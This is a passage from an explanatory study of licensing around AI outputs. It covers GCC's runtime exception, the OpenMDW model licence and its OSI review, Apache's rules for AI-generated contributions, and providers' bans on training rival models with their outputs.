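### How the 2009 exception discouraged proprietary plug-ins

When the FSF published version 3 of the GPL in 2007, it had to rewrite GCC's exception to fit, and it used the rewrite to deal with a second problem. Researchers wanted GCC to accept plug-ins, add-on modules that would let them try a new optimisation without first mastering the whole compiler. The FSF worried that companies would use plug-ins to combine GCC with proprietary optimisers. A small free plug-in could save GCC's intermediate representation, its half-translated version of a program, to disk. A proprietary optimiser could then improve the saved file, and another plug-in could read it back in. Because the optimiser only read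 and wrote a file format, it would probably not count as derived from GCC, so the GPL would not cover it. Kuhn compares the optimiser to OpenOffice, which can open Microsoft Word files without being derived from Word.

David Edelsohn, Eben Moglen and a few others found a way to discourage this. The FSF had no claim on the optimiser, but it did have one on the library code inside every program that came out at the end. The Free Software Foundation's *GCC Runtime Library Exception* (2009) lets people distribute compiled programs on whatever terms they like, "provided that all Target Code was generated by Eligible Compilation Processes". Target code is the compiler's finished product, such as machine code. The compilation process begins with code in a language meant for people to write and ends with target code, and saving the intermediate representation to disk does not end it. A process is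 eligible if it uses GCC alone or with GPL-compatible software, or if it uses nothing based on GCC. The FSF's FAQ works through the common cases:

| How someone builds the program | Does the permission apply? |
|---|---|
| GCC alone, or with a GPL-compatible plug-in | Yes |
| A proprietary tool writes source code, which GCC compiles | Yes |
| GCC compiles, then a proprietary assembler or linker finishes the job | Yes |
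| A proprietary compiler with no GCC code, linked to GCC's libraries | Yes |
| GCC with a proprietary plug-in that alters the code during compilation | No |

The exception does not forbid running a proprietary optimiser, but a company that used one with GCC would lose the permission for everything it compiled that way, and would have to put those programs under the GPL if it distributed them. Few makers of proprietary software would accept that, so the optimiser would have few customers. Ordinary users of GCC kept the freedom they had.

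The condition also uses the phrase "provided that", which was at issue in the model-train case, so someone who distributes the program without meeting the condition probably infringes the FSF's copyright.

Developers could still get around the rule. In the comment thread *The new GCC runtime library exemption* (2009), the GCC developer Joe Buck accepted that determined developers would find ways, and thought the wording was useful mainly because it made the FSF more comfortable with plug-ins. Companies could also avoid GCC's libraries. Another commenter pointed out that Adobe had built a proprietary optimiser into its own version of LLVM, a rival compiler with a more permissive licence. The exception did at least help GCC get plug-ins, in 2010, but it is impossible to know how many proprietary ones it prevented.

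### Faults in the text, and no ruling on it

Kuhn, one of the drafters, logged 188 hours on the exception over sixteen months, but the version published on 27 January 2009 still had faults. Ian Lance Taylor, a GCC developer, listed them in *GCC Runtime Library Exception* (2009). Java programmers often used a proprietary compiler to produce byte code, an intermediate form, and then used GCC to turn it into machine code. The January text probably made programs compiled this way ineligible for the exception, which would have accidentally put ordinary Java programs under the GPL. *Developments in the GCC world* (Edge, 2009) reported that the next release of GCC was waiting for a correction. One developer had warned that if GCC were released with a loophole in the exception, people could keep using that version on the old terms whatever the FSF did later. The revised text of 31 March allows Java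 byte code as a starting point.

Another of Taylor's points depends more on the FSF's explanation than on the exception itself. Read literally, even the revised text lets people combine the library only with files that need it or use its interface, which excludes unrelated code. The FAQ, however, treats every source file as covered if it contains no source code from GCC's libraries. A user with an unrelated file would have to rely on the FAQ and, if the FSF changed its position, on estoppel.

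Florian Weimer, a developer of the Linux distribution Debian, raised a stranger case in *GCC 4.4 run-time license and non-GPLv3 compilers* (2009). The compiler for the language Objective Caml was free software, but its licence was incompatible with the GPL, and it was itself written in Objective Caml. If Debian built it with the new GCC, it would contain GCC's library and so count as based on GCC. On a strict reading of the exception, nothing it then compiled would qualify, including the next copy of itself. Weimer asked the FSF to clarify. The FSF had apparently not replied when Klose (2009) and a colleague decided the problem should not hold up the new GCC. They suggested reviewing every compiler in Debian, but by August nobody seemed to have done so.

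No court appears to have ruled on either exception, and the Debian episode is about as close as anyone came to a dispute. Kenner (2009), in *Add GPL compatibility check for plugins*, argued that a plug-in which uses GCC's data structures is derived from GCC, but added that nobody had litigated such questions and hoped that nobody would. Valimaki (2005), in a law journal, found the legal concept of a derivative program ambiguous, yet developers went on using the GPL to govern their projects. The lack of a ruling hardly matters for the permission itself, because the party most likely to object is the one that granted it. The condition about plug-ins is less certain, since a company with enough at stake might have challenged it in court and won.

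### What carries over to AI models

The FSF could settle the matter for users because it owned the code that caused the problem. A company that makes an AI model is usually not in that position, because the model does not paste its weights or its maker's source code into the functions it generates. By the test the GNU Project applied to gperf, even a model under the GPL would not normally pass the GPL on to its outputs. A maker that waives its claims therefore gives up much less than the FSF did.

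When a model does copy, it usually copies from its training data, most of which belongs to other people, and the model's maker cannot waive their rights. Users also have no easy way to check whether output contains copied material. Bison inserts much the same skeleton every time, with a notice in the file that identifies it and sets out the terms, whereas a model might reproduce a passage from any of millions of programs, usually without its original notice.

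The plug-in condition is even harder to imitate. It worked because the GPL applied to anyone who lost the permission, even if they had never dealt with the FSF. If nobody owns copyright in a model's outputs, the maker can enforce a condition on their use only through its contract with the user.

Compilers and AI models also differ in what the user contributes to the output. A compiled program carries over what the programmer wrote, so the programmer's copyright in the source code extends to it. A prompt usually gives the user no copyright in the output, at least in the Copyright Office's view. The difference is smaller when a programmer asks a model to translate their own code into another programming language, because the output may then keep much of the input's expression, as gperf's does.

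The precedent fits best where an AI coding tool adds its vendor's own templates or library code to every project. The vendor owns that code and knows exactly what it is, so a notice like Bison's at the top of each file would give users the same assurance about the vendor's code.

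## OpenMDW, a model licence that gives up control of outputs

A notice like Bison's covers the code of one tool, but any maker of an open-weight model can adopt OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights), a licence that includes a sentence about outputs. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects, wrote the licence. It came out in May 2025, and version 1.1 followed a year later.

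OpenMDW was written mainly to meet academic researchers' request for one licence covering a whole model release, rather than to deal with outputs. The foundation was promoting a scheme for grading how open a release is, and researchers who wanted to follow it found it hard to tell which licence belonged on which part, according to Michael Dolan (2026), who runs the foundation's legal programmes. He gives this account in *For Approval*, the mailing-list thread in which he submitted version 1.1 of the licence to the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that decides which licences count as open source.

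### What each clause does

The licence is about 400 words long. Anyone who exercises the rights it grants accepts its terms by doing so, without having to click on anything. Those rights cover the "Model Materials", meaning one or more models, including their architecture and weights, and any related data, documentation and software that the provider supplies under the licence. The provider chooses what to supply, so it can release the weights and keep the training data private.

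Recipients may "deal in the Model Materials without restriction" under copyright, patents, trade secrets and database rights. Naming all four is a sensible precaution, because it is unclear which kind of right, if any, protects model weights. People who pass the materials on must include the licence and keep any notices of copyright and origin, but they don't have to publish their own changes.

Under the termination clause, a recipient loses all these rights if they file or join a lawsuit claiming that the Model Materials infringe a patent or copyright. The clause does not apply to a recipient who is only responding to a similar suit that someone else started. In version 1.0, which SPDX reproduces, only patent suits ended the rights. Adding copyright suits was the only substantive change in version 1.1.

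OpenMDW "does not impose any restrictions or obligations" on using, modifying or sharing outputs. In its closing disclaimers, the provider gives no warranty, not even that the materials are free of other people's rights, and accepts no liability. The recipient is "solely responsible" for clearing any such rights.

Dolan compares OpenMDW with two older software licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, which model makers also use:

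| | MIT | Apache 2.0 | OpenMDW 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Software and its documentation | Works of authorship, mainly software | Models and related data, documentation and software |
| Patent rights | Not mentioned | Expressly granted | Expressly granted |
| Duties when passing it on | Keep the licence and copyright notice | Keep the licence and notices, mark changed files | Keep the licence and notices |
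| Lawsuits that end rights | None | Patent suits over the work | Patent or copyright suits over the materials |
| What the person suing loses | Nothing | The patent licence | All rights under the licence |
| Outputs | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No restrictions |

### Whether anyone needed the output clause

Dolan mentions outputs because commercial providers had begun to restrict them while the common open-source licences did not address them. Matt White (2025), who manages the foundation's AI work, raises the same issue for users in *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge*. He thinks people are often unsure whether a model's provider has any claim to the text or code they generate with it.

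Brian Behlendorf, an early developer of the Apache web server who used to work with the Linux Foundation, complained in *OpenMDW license* (Behlendorf, 2025) that the text emphasised things that didn't need stating. He noted that the licences of GCC and LibreOffice don't cover those programs' outputs either. He suspected that a guide to publishing models under existing permissive licences would have been enough.

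He is largely right about the law. GCC is an awkward example because the FSF had to write an exception for it, but a letter typed in LibreOffice is a fair one. The MIT licence on a model likewise doesn't normally apply to the model's outputs. But nobody expects a word processor's licence to regulate letters, whereas several well-known model licences do regulate outputs, so users have some reason to wonder whether a licence that doesn't mention outputs restricts them. Like the leases that restated the law, the output clause probably reassures cautious users about a freedom they mostly had already.

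If the payroll company's coding assistant ran on an OpenMDW model that the company had downloaded, the model's maker could not use the licence to stop the company from selling the time-zone function or training another model on it. Read literally, though, the clause is slightly narrower than a waiver, because it covers only what "this agreement" imposes. It does not promise that the maker will never sue, nor does it transfer any copyright the maker might have in outputs, and in Britain the maker might have some, on the reasoning of the arcade game case. A court would probably still treat the clause as permission because the rest of the grant is so broad, and estoppel would help a user who had relied on it. An express and irrevocable waiver would have been clearer.

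The clause also doesn't bind anyone else who gives users access to the model. A cloud company can run an OpenMDW model on its own servers and rent out access under terms that restrict outputs. Because this doesn't involve distributing any Model Materials, the company doesn't even have to show its customers the licence.

Third parties keep all their claims, and under the disclaimers the payroll company has to deal with them. Behlendorf thought the disclaimers might make matters worse if people relied on them. A user who receives an infringement claim over ordinary open-source code can remove the disputed file and rebuild the program, but the user of a model may not have the training data, and so may have no quick way to remove the disputed material.

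### NVIDIA and the other adopters

Version 1.0 spread slowly. By August 2026 Dolan knew of at least eight organisations that had released models under it, among them IBM, ByteDance and the University of Luxembourg. The foundation published version 1.1 on 28 May 2026, and NVIDIA announced that it would use the licence for future releases in four model families, including language models and models for robots. Arcee AI then moved its Trinity language models to version 1.1, and Poolside chose it for its Laguna 2.1 coding models.

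*OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), a post on the project's blog, gives the latest count: 48 separate releases from 12 publishers as of 31 August. NVIDIA accounted for 30 of them. The count excludes mirrors and compressed copies made by other people.

The counters also found releases with the wrong licence label. The page for one model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has at times listed a different licence, although the licence file in the same repository contained OpenMDW. Anyone filtering models by label would have got the terms wrong, however clear the licence text was.

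Dolan says the change in version 1.1 was inspired by NVIDIA's own model licence, which already ended the rights of people who sued over copyright. The foundation made the change after hearing from corporate legal teams, and it probably helped to win over NVIDIA, the licence's largest user. NVIDIA gave up a term too, because its licence for the Nemotron models also penalised people who sued over outputs and OpenMDW does not.

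### Why a copyright suit ends the licence

The OSI checks licences against its Open Source Definition, a list of ten criteria, after a public discussion. Dolan submitted version 1.1 on 13 August 2026. Most of the argument was about termination, which Stefano Maffulli (2026), a former head of the OSI, described as the main objection in his summary of the thread.

Modern open-source licences usually penalise only patent suits. Under OpenMDW 1.1, a developer who sued over a model's weights would also lose the right to use Python code that came with them. Richard Fontana (2026), a lawyer at Red Hat and former OSI board member, questioned whether that should happen to a programmer who recognises their own code in a model's output and sues.

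Dolan answered that a claim about an output alone does not end the licence. He pointed out that a person can use the image editor GIMP to copy a protected picture without making GIMP an infringing work. Only a suit claiming that the Model Materials themselves infringe ends the licence.

The line between claims about the materials and claims about outputs is clear on paper but may be hard to keep to in court. A programmer who finds their code in an output will often want to argue that the weights contain a copy of it, and the Munich court accepted a similar argument in the song-lyrics case. The licence also covers claims that the materials "indirectly" infringe. Indirect infringement normally means helping someone else to infringe, and a model would mostly do that through its outputs. Dolan reads "indirectly" more narrowly, but a judge might not.

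His main argument for the clause is symmetry, meaning that nobody should use a licence while telling a court that the licensed material is unlawful. When lawyers drafted Apache 2.0 in 2004, a legal attack on software would usually have been a patent claim. Models are built from huge collections of other people's work, so their makers mainly fear copyright claims.

Dolan was at IBM when the software company SCO claimed rights in the Linux kernel. SCO kept distributing Linux and offering to sell licences to it while attacking it in court. Dolan considers this incoherent and says OpenMDW 1.1 rules it out "prospectively", so that nobody has to argue about estoppel afterwards. The same argument supports explicit terms in general, but here the terms restrict the user rather than the model's maker.

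Pamela Chestek (2026), an open-source lawyer, described a much more sympathetic claimant than SCO. Suppose a developer publishes a package under the MIT licence, and a model maker includes it in an OpenMDW release but breaks the MIT terms, perhaps by deleting the copyright notice. If the developer also uses the model and sues, they lose the right to use it. Chestek thinks the comparison with patents fails here. A company can infringe a patent without knowing about it, but it can infringe copyright only by copying, so the clause may protect someone who copied deliberately from a person who did nothing wrong.

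Dolan replied that the developer can write letters or negotiate without risking the licence, and can still sue for damages and an injunction. Dolan added that suing only means they have to stop using a model they say is unlawful, and there are plenty of others. Chestek called the clause "a much blunter instrument" than estoppel, which lets a judge consider how the claimant behaved. Dolan agreed that it was blunt, but thought a rule everyone can read in advance is fairer than one a judge applies later.

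Under the clause, a claimant can still sue but loses the model by doing so, and this does more harm the more the claimant has built on it. Someone who downloaded the model last week can switch to another, but a small firm that has spent a year adapting it to its product may drop a good claim rather than lose it. Kevin Fleming (2026) points out that anyone with a copy of a program can inspect it for stolen code, but nobody can inspect a set of weights in that way. The firm might therefore have to sue, and lose the model, before it could find out whether its claim was any good.

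Model makers also have reason to worry about being sued. Dolan argued that small publishers can't afford to defend a copyright suit, and said that one, which he didn't name, had already decided against releasing a model for this reason. He also noted that the Llama licences, which Meta uses for its models, are harsher because they end a user's rights even if the user's claim is about outputs. A developer who wants to keep the right to bring any claim can choose a model under MIT or Apache 2.0.

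It is also uncertain how much a claimant would lose under the clause. John Colagioia (2026) quotes a message whose writer concedes that nobody yet knows what legal regime, if any, protects models. If none does, a claimant who had lost the licence could perhaps keep running the weights, because the licence contains no promise to stop. The same would not apply to the code that came with them.

### "Solely responsible" and "Model Materials"

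Chestek's second complaint was about the disclaimers. The licence grants its rights "subject to your compliance with this agreement" and makes the recipient solely responsible for clearing other people's rights. If this responsibility is a duty under the agreement, a recipient who fails to trace every copyright holder behind a model's training data is in breach, and the provider might be able to withdraw the licence.

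Dolan argued that the paragraph only allocates risk, since it does not contain the words "you shall" and Apache 2.0 has a similar phrase in its disclaimers. If the paragraph created duties, Dolan said, every user would have to investigate a model before running it, which no permissive licence requires. Chestek replied that a standard manual on contract drafting classes "is responsible for" as language of obligation, though a confusing form of it. She added that courts try to give every provision some effect, so a judge might look for something more in this paragraph because the licence already disclaims all warranties. She suggested replacing the phrase with "It is recommended that you".

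Dolan's reading is more natural, but he conceded that the criticism of the drafting was probably fair. He offered to explain the intended meaning in the project's FAQ, since models already released keep the text they came with. An FAQ is weaker protection here than it was for GCC, whose FAQ came from the owner of the code. The Linux Foundation only maintains the OpenMDW text, and the licensors are companies such as NVIDIA, which have not promised to read it as the foundation does.

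Fontana worried about how much a claimant could lose. The Model Materials can include several models and "all related artifacts", and the licence does not require the provider to release them together. He imagined a claimant suing over one model hosted on one website and losing the rights to the documentation of two others published elsewhere. Dolan replied that "Model Materials" covers only what the provider supplied under the agreement in question, not its whole catalogue. He agreed that providers should make the boundary clear and liked Fontana's idea of listing the contents of each release. But he wanted to leave the licence unchanged and put this in guidance, which helps only if providers follow it.

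### An undecided review

The two sides also disagreed about what the OSI was supposed to judge. Simon Phipps (2026), a former OSI president, knew of no approved licence that withdrew rights because of a copyright claim, and argued that a licence that did so could not guarantee the freedom to run the program. Dolan then found one, a little-known licence from the library organisation OCLC that ends when a user sues a contributor for any kind of intellectual property infringement. He argued that the Open Source Definition has no rule on termination and that critics who wanted one should propose an amendment. Fontana replied that past approvals do not bind the OSI, and that its published process lets it reject a licence that meets every criterion but fails to provide "software freedom". Dolan quoted a message from Luis Villa, another participant, objecting that the OSI had never defined the term.

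Carlo Piana (2026), who expected to take part in the decision, said tentatively on 31 August that retaliation against people who sue should be proportionate. He suggested that a claimant might lose the software in dispute and the model it supports but keep unrelated documentation and tools. Dolan had already rejected a similar idea because a claimant could then sue over the weights and keep everything else. Piana also wanted the text to protect people who had received the model from a claimant but were not involved in the lawsuit. He later described the extreme case, in which one company controls something a whole market needs, so nobody can risk suing it. OpenMDW is far from that case, with 48 releases and many rival models.

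The Open Source Initiative's *August 2026 Archives by thread* (2026) lists 102 messages, most of them about OpenMDW, and the discussion had reached no decision by the end of the month. Little of the discussion affects the output clause, which is identical in both versions. Chestek said she could accept version 1.0, in which copyright suits have no effect on the licence, if the foundation clarified the wording on responsibility.

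## How the Apache Software Foundation sorts AI tools by their terms

The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts more than 300 open-source projects, must decide which AI tools' terms are acceptable for the code it publishes. It releases its software under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code for any purpose. It could not honestly offer that licence if an AI tool's maker kept control over part of the code.

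In *Updating contributor guidance around AI generated code*, Curcuru asked whether Apache should discourage or prohibit contributions that were merely blocks of AI-generated code. He expected the question to come up often and wanted a written answer to point people to. Apache chose not to prohibit such contributions. According to Shaposhnik in *ASF Legal Committee Issues Generative AI Guidance to Contributors*, Apache's legal committee usually answers such questions one by one, but thought this topic was too important and fast-moving for that. The committee published a dedicated page in 2023.

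### What a contributor has to check

The Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Generative Tooling Guidance*, as revised in August 2026, allows AI-generated code on several conditions. One is that the tool's terms must not restrict the use of its output in any way inconsistent with the OSI's Open Source Definition, under which anyone may redistribute and modify the software and use it in any field, including business. A tool whose terms allow only non-commercial use of its output therefore doesn't meet this condition.

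Since August, the terms must also give the contributor enough rights to license the output to Apache. Contributors sign an agreement stating that they are entitled to license what they submit, and Apache now wants them to check that the clause on outputs in the tool's terms supports this statement.

The new requirement is awkward where nobody owns the output. A vendor that assigns its rights, "if any", satisfies the wording even if it has none to assign. The plain MIT licence has no clause on outputs, so on a literal reading the output of a model released under it might not qualify, although nothing restricts that output. OpenMDW mentions outputs, but it lifts restrictions on them without transferring any rights.

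The remaining conditions are about other people's work. At least one of three things must be true: the output is of a kind that copyright would not protect even if a person had written it, it contains no third-party material, or the contributor has permission to use any that it contains. Contributors can look for copied material with a code scanner or with a tool that flags similarities to its training data. Apache acknowledges that these checks won't always give reasonable certainty, because many tools don't flag similarities and scanners detect only known open-source code. It also recommends naming the tool in the commit message, the note that accompanies a change to the code.

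### The JSON licence

Apache was assessing other people's licences long before it had to assess AI terms. It puts licences similar to its own in Category A, those that need some care in Category B, and those it does not allow in its products in Category X. Reasons for putting a licence in Category X include limits on the field of use and wording whose legal meaning is unclear.

The JSON licence has both faults. JSON is a common text format for exchanging data. Douglas Crockford, who popularised it, released some software for it under the MIT licence with one extra sentence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." In *Category X for AI*, a 2023 talk at an Apache conference, Burch asked who decides what counts as evil, and whether the answer changes over time or between countries. After a long debate over the sentence, Apache moved the licence to Category X in 2016, and its projects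 had to find replacement software.

A lawsuit over the sentence was never likely. According to Black Duck, a company that checks software for licensing problems, Apache based its decision on how risky the licence looked to its more conservative users. For the same reason, Apache later barred two joke licences, one of which applied only to people who did not believe its author existed, despite an objection that joke licences were unenforceable and therefore harmless. Its policy now rejects subjective restrictions when the licence does not say who judges whether they have been met.

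This was a sensible decision. A company's lawyer can check whether a product carries the right copyright notice, but not whether the company's use of the software is good. Crockford's sentence was public, short and easy to read, but it still made users less certain of their legal position. Explicit terms lower legal risk only if readers can tell from them whether they are complying.

### The draft review of August 2026

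In August 2026 the Apache Software Foundation published a draft that applies a similar scheme to AI tools. *Checking a Generative AI Tool's Terms of Use* introduces the scheme, and a table gives results for dozens of tools. Every page carries a notice that the draft is under review and is not yet Apache guidance.

Apache does not appear to have adopted it. The notice was still on the results page on 1 September, and the guidance in force in early December does not mention the review. That guidance still includes Apache's older position that telling developers which tools to use is not in its interest, which is hard to reconcile with publishing a table of results.

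The Apache Software Foundation's *Generative AI Tool Terms* has contributors look for four things:

- who owns the output
- whether any restrictions follow the output into the software that contains it
- whether people who later receive the code would owe the vendor anything
- whether the answers depend on the plan or on a particular feature

The answers lead to one of three categories, unless the contributor cannot get hold of the terms:

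| Result | What the contributor finds | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A-like | The vendor gives the user the output or claims no rights in it, and nothing restricts it | Contribute it, if the other conditions are met |
| B-like | Nothing clearly blocks the output, but there is something to deal with | Stay on the right plan, avoid a feature, or check the terms of the underlying model |
| X-like | The vendor owns the output, restricts its use, or imposes duties on recipients | Leave it out |
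| Terms not obtained | The contract is confidential or missing | Hold the output back, rewrite it, or regenerate it with another tool |

The draft depends on a distinction between rules that bind only the tool's user and rules that also bind people who receive the output. Rate limits, payment terms and most acceptable-use rules bind only the user. So does DeepSeek's requirement that users of its hosted service label published output as AI-generated, which they can meet by naming the tool in the commit message. But some models on Amazon's Bedrock service attach watermarks or other data about the output's origin, and Amazon's terms forbid both the customer and any end user to remove them. Because that rule also binds recipients, output with such data falls in the X-like category.

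A court might well decide that an end user who never agreed to Amazon's terms can remove the watermark. The draft relies on the terms as written, without predicting whether a court would enforce them. As with the JSON licence, this means Apache's users don't have to settle a legal question before using the code.

### How ChatGPT went from failing to passing

In its results table, the Apache Software Foundation lists ChatGPT's free and paid individual plans as passing and comments that the user owns the output. In 2023, Apache had used ChatGPT as its example of a tool that failed. Its guidance then stated that "ChatGPT's terms are inconsistent" with the Open Source Definition and advised caution about using ChatGPT for documentation.

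Apache did not identify the offending clause. It was probably OpenAI's ban on customers using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" (OpenAI, 2023). An open-source licence could not contain such a ban, because the Open Source Definition does not allow a licence to exclude a field of use.

By June 2024 Apache had deleted both remarks. It gave no reason in the change, titled *Generative Tooling Guidance Improvements*. In the same change, Apache removed a favourable mention of an Amazon coding tool and told contributors not to "second guess" vendors' terms. The closest it came to an explanation was the title of another edit to the same page, *Remove mentions of vendors*. Apache may have decided to stop naming companies without changing its mind about OpenAI's terms. A year later, Ariel Weisberg, a developer on the Apache Cassandra mailing list, was still citing those terms as an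 example of incompatible ones.

OpenAI has kept the ban, which appeared in its EU terms in 2026 according to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms. Apache's draft therefore reaches a different result from the 2023 guidance on what is probably the same clause. The draft's entry for ChatGPT does not explain why, but under its entry for Lovable, an app-building service with a similar ban, the ban binds the user and not the people who receive the code. A rival laboratory does not promise OpenAI anything by downloading ChatGPT-written code from an Apache project, whether or not OpenAI could enforce the ban against the user who generated it.

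### Windsurf, Gemini and Qwen

Windsurf, a coding tool from the company Cognition, does not meet Apache's criteria on its free, Pro and Teams plans. Its terms grant the output for internal business purposes, which does not cover Apache's practice of publishing its code publicly. They also restrict the use of output in competing products and attach conditions about exports and sanctions.

A Windsurf user probably breaks the terms by contributing the code to Apache at all, while a ChatGPT user does not. This difference matters more than whether the terms bind the user or travel with the output, which does not fully explain the result. Someone who downloads Windsurf-generated code from Apache has made no promise to Cognition, just as the rival laboratory has made none to OpenAI. The reasoning is explicit in the draft's treatment of Codestral 22B, a coding model from the French company Mistral.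 Mistral claims no ownership of the output, but its licence allows only testing, research and similar uses, so a contributor would breach it just by generating code for an Apache project.

Such a breach may matter only to the vendor and the user. In a November 2025 discussion logged by OpenStack (2025), a cloud software project, one developer argued that a vendor might ban their account for breaking its terms but that this should not affect their code. Another participant had heard a different interpretation and wanted the foundation's lawyers to agree on one. The first developer's argument is strong in the United States, where the vendor probably has no copyright in unedited output. In Britain, the vendor might own copyright in the output, which the code could then infringe. Apache does not have to resolve this question because it refuses the output.

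Google's Gemini mostly passes, but its grounding features fail. With grounding, the model looks up information, for example through Google Search or Google Maps, and bases its answer on what it finds. On Google's cloud platform, customers, end users and third parties may not cache, resell or train on grounded results. A programmer can therefore contribute a sorting function that Gemini wrote without grounding, but not a paragraph of documentation that it wrote with search grounding switched on, even if both came from the same account.

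Whether Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models pass depends on their size. The versions with 0.5, 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters have the Apache licence and pass, but the version with 3 billion fails because its research licence forbids commercial use. Someone who picks that version because it runs well on their laptop could easily miss this. The draft therefore advises projects to record the plan, the feature and the date, not just that a tool "is fine".

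The draft's treatment of the newer Qwen3.8 family seems inconsistent. The 27-billion-parameter version, which is under the Apache licence, passes, while the 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship fails. Companies that sell access to the flagship, or run a coding assistant on it, need a separate licence once their revenue exceeds $50 million over twelve months, and very large products must display the model's name. Neither condition restricts the code that the model writes. The Kimi K2 models, from the Chinese company Moonshot, have the same rule about displaying the name, with the same thresholds, and the draft puts them in the B-like category because the rule applies to products built on the model and not to generated code. The flagship's extra licence requirement also applies to businesses built on the model, so by the draft's reasoning the flagship probably should not have failed.

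### What the check cannot catch

Apache relies on contributors to check the terms of the AI tools they use. Under the Apache Software Foundation's *Generative AI Tool Terms*, they don't have to file anything but should be able to say what they used and which terms they read. Project managers may ask, but they usually can't verify the answer. In the Cassandra discussion, Jeremiah Jordan wrote, "We can't know what someone did on their laptop," and doubted that anyone could maintain and enforce a list of acceptable tools. Weisberg found Apache's conditions either impossible or trivial to meet, depending on the interpretation.

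Vendors also change their terms often. Each result in the table has a review date, and a check covers only the terms in force when the contributor submitted the code.

The table is more useful to a hobbyist on a standard plan than to an engineer at a large company, which may have negotiated its own agreement with the tool's vendor. Suppose the programmer at the payroll company offers the time-zone function to an Apache project. If the company has such an agreement, the public terms may not apply, and no entry in the table covers the agreement. The programmer may never have seen it. The draft suggests asking whoever holds the contract, and allows contributors to discuss confidential terms privately with Apache's legal volunteers. If that fails, the programmer has to rewrite the function or generate it again with a tool whose terms they can read.

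Contributors may not fill such gaps with a vendor's FAQ or blog post, and Apache does not expect them to look beyond the terms for clarification. This makes the check simpler but leaves unclear wording unresolved. For example, the explanation Dolan offered to add to OpenMDW's FAQ would not help an Apache contributor much.

Acceptable terms also don't show whether a tool's output contains copied material. David Capwell, another Cassandra developer, asked a model general questions about the database at three randomness settings. Each time, the answer included one sentence copied word for word from a particular outside website, though Capwell did not check whether it was under copyright. An indemnity doesn't solve this problem either. The Apache Software Foundation's *Generative AI Tool Terms* advises that an indemnity is a benefit and not a clearance, since a vendor can offer one and still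 restrict the output.

### What developers know about the terms

Apache's system relies on contributors to read the terms, but many developers say they don't. For *Developer Perspectives on Licensing and Copyright Issues Arising from Generative AI* (2025), Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues surveyed 574 developers in early 2024. Among the 497 who used AI tools in their work, 11% said they always read the terms of service in full and 28% did so for some tools. Another 36% said they did no more than skim them, and 26% said they never looked at them.

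Even these figures probably exaggerate how much programmers care about terms. People tend to overstate how conscientious they are, and the shoppers whose browsing Bakos and colleagues tracked almost never opened a software licence. The sample may also be skewed. Stalnaker and colleagues emailed 30,659 GitHub users who had shown an interest in AI coding projects, and fewer than 2% gave usable answers. Those who answered a long survey about copyright may well care more about terms than most programmers do.

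Some developers who didn't read the terms relied on other people to do it. One trusted the legal department, which had approved the tools, and said of any licensing problem that "it's kind of their problem from my perspective". Another expected to hear about bad terms online. Relying on others is reasonable for a busy programmer, and it is the best argument for adopting something like Apache's table.

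The developers also disagreed about who owns AI-generated code. They could choose more than one answer:

| Who owns the code | Share of 554 developers |
|---|---|
| No one | 44% |
| The person who wrote the prompt, or their employer | 36% |
| The creators of the training data | 28% |
| The makers of the model | 9% |
| Don't know or no opinion | 10% |

The most popular answer is close to the US Copyright Office's view of unedited output, and the second most popular matches what most providers aim for in their terms. The creators of the training data can own, at most, the parts of the output copied from their work. Three quarters of the developers were confident or very confident in their answer, although courts had not settled the question. Only 12% of the whole sample had any formal training in copyright or the legal side of AI code generation.

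Few developers could rely on their employer's records either. Of the 445 whose organisations allowed AI tools at least in part, only 19% knew of any process for documenting the use of those tools. If asked a year later which plan and terms applied to a contribution, a developer would often have to guess.

### Other projects' rules

Several open-source projects have adopted a similar condition. Trusted Firmware's *AI Policy*, which covers security software for processors, requires that a tool's terms not restrict output in ways inconsistent with the project's licence or the Open Source Definition. It credits Apache and the Linux Foundation for the text. The policies are similar partly by design, since Shaposhnik thanked the Linux Foundation for encouraging open-source foundations to agree on policies that would not differ too much. WordPress' *AI Guidelines* also rule out tools because of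 what their terms forbid, and treat this as a matter of compatibility with the GPL.

Other projects assign responsibility differently. The OpenInfra Foundation, which hosts OpenStack, has checklists for contributors and reviewers and requires contributions to be compatible with the project's open-source licence. For the Linux distribution Fedora, *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025) makes contributors vouch for licence compliance and disclose significant use of AI. On the mailing list for developers of the version-control system Git, one participant proposed copying the policy of the emulator project QEMU and declining any contribution believed to include AI-generated content. Under that proposal, developers would not need to read a tool's terms, because even the most generous terms would not make AI-generated content acceptable.

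## Bans on using outputs to train rival models

Apache's draft lets contributors submit code from ChatGPT because OpenAI's ban on building competing models binds only the person who generated the code. It is doubtful that the ban binds even that person. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google either give users whatever rights exist in outputs or claim none themselves, but all three forbid users to build competing models with those outputs.

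The bans mainly target distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions, saves the answers, and trains a weaker model on them until it answers similarly. The strong model's weights never leave its owner's servers. In 2023 researchers at Stanford built a small chatbot called Alpaca this way, using Meta's Llama weights and answers from an OpenAI model. AI companies also distil their own large models to make cheaper ones.

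### The wording of the bans

Henderson and Lemley collected providers' terms from 2023 to early 2025:

| Provider | Who owns outputs | What users may not do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The user, who receives any rights OpenAI has (December 2024) | Use output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" (March 2023) |
| Anthropic | The user receives any rights Anthropic has, "subject to your compliance with our Terms" (May 2024) | Use the service to develop competing products, including by training AI models (May 2024) |
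| Google, for developers using Gemini | Google "won't claim ownership" (February 2025) | Use the service "to develop models that compete with the Services" (February 2025) |

According to *License to Distill*, a legal analysis by the venture capital firm Variant, OpenAI has kept its ban, and in 2026 Anthropic's customer terms forbade using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Variant invests in companies that could benefit if distillation is legal.

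OpenAI's ban covers what people do with the output, while Anthropic's and Google's cover what people use the service for. A company that kept two years of ordinary answers and only then decided to train a rival model on them would breach OpenAI's term, but it could argue that it never used Claude or Gemini for that purpose.

What counts as competing is also unclear. If the payroll company used its AI assistant's answers to train a small model to spot errors in time sheets, it would hardly be competing with OpenAI. But Anthropic's 2024 wording mentioned training "any" machine learning model, so a cautious lawyer might have advised against the project.

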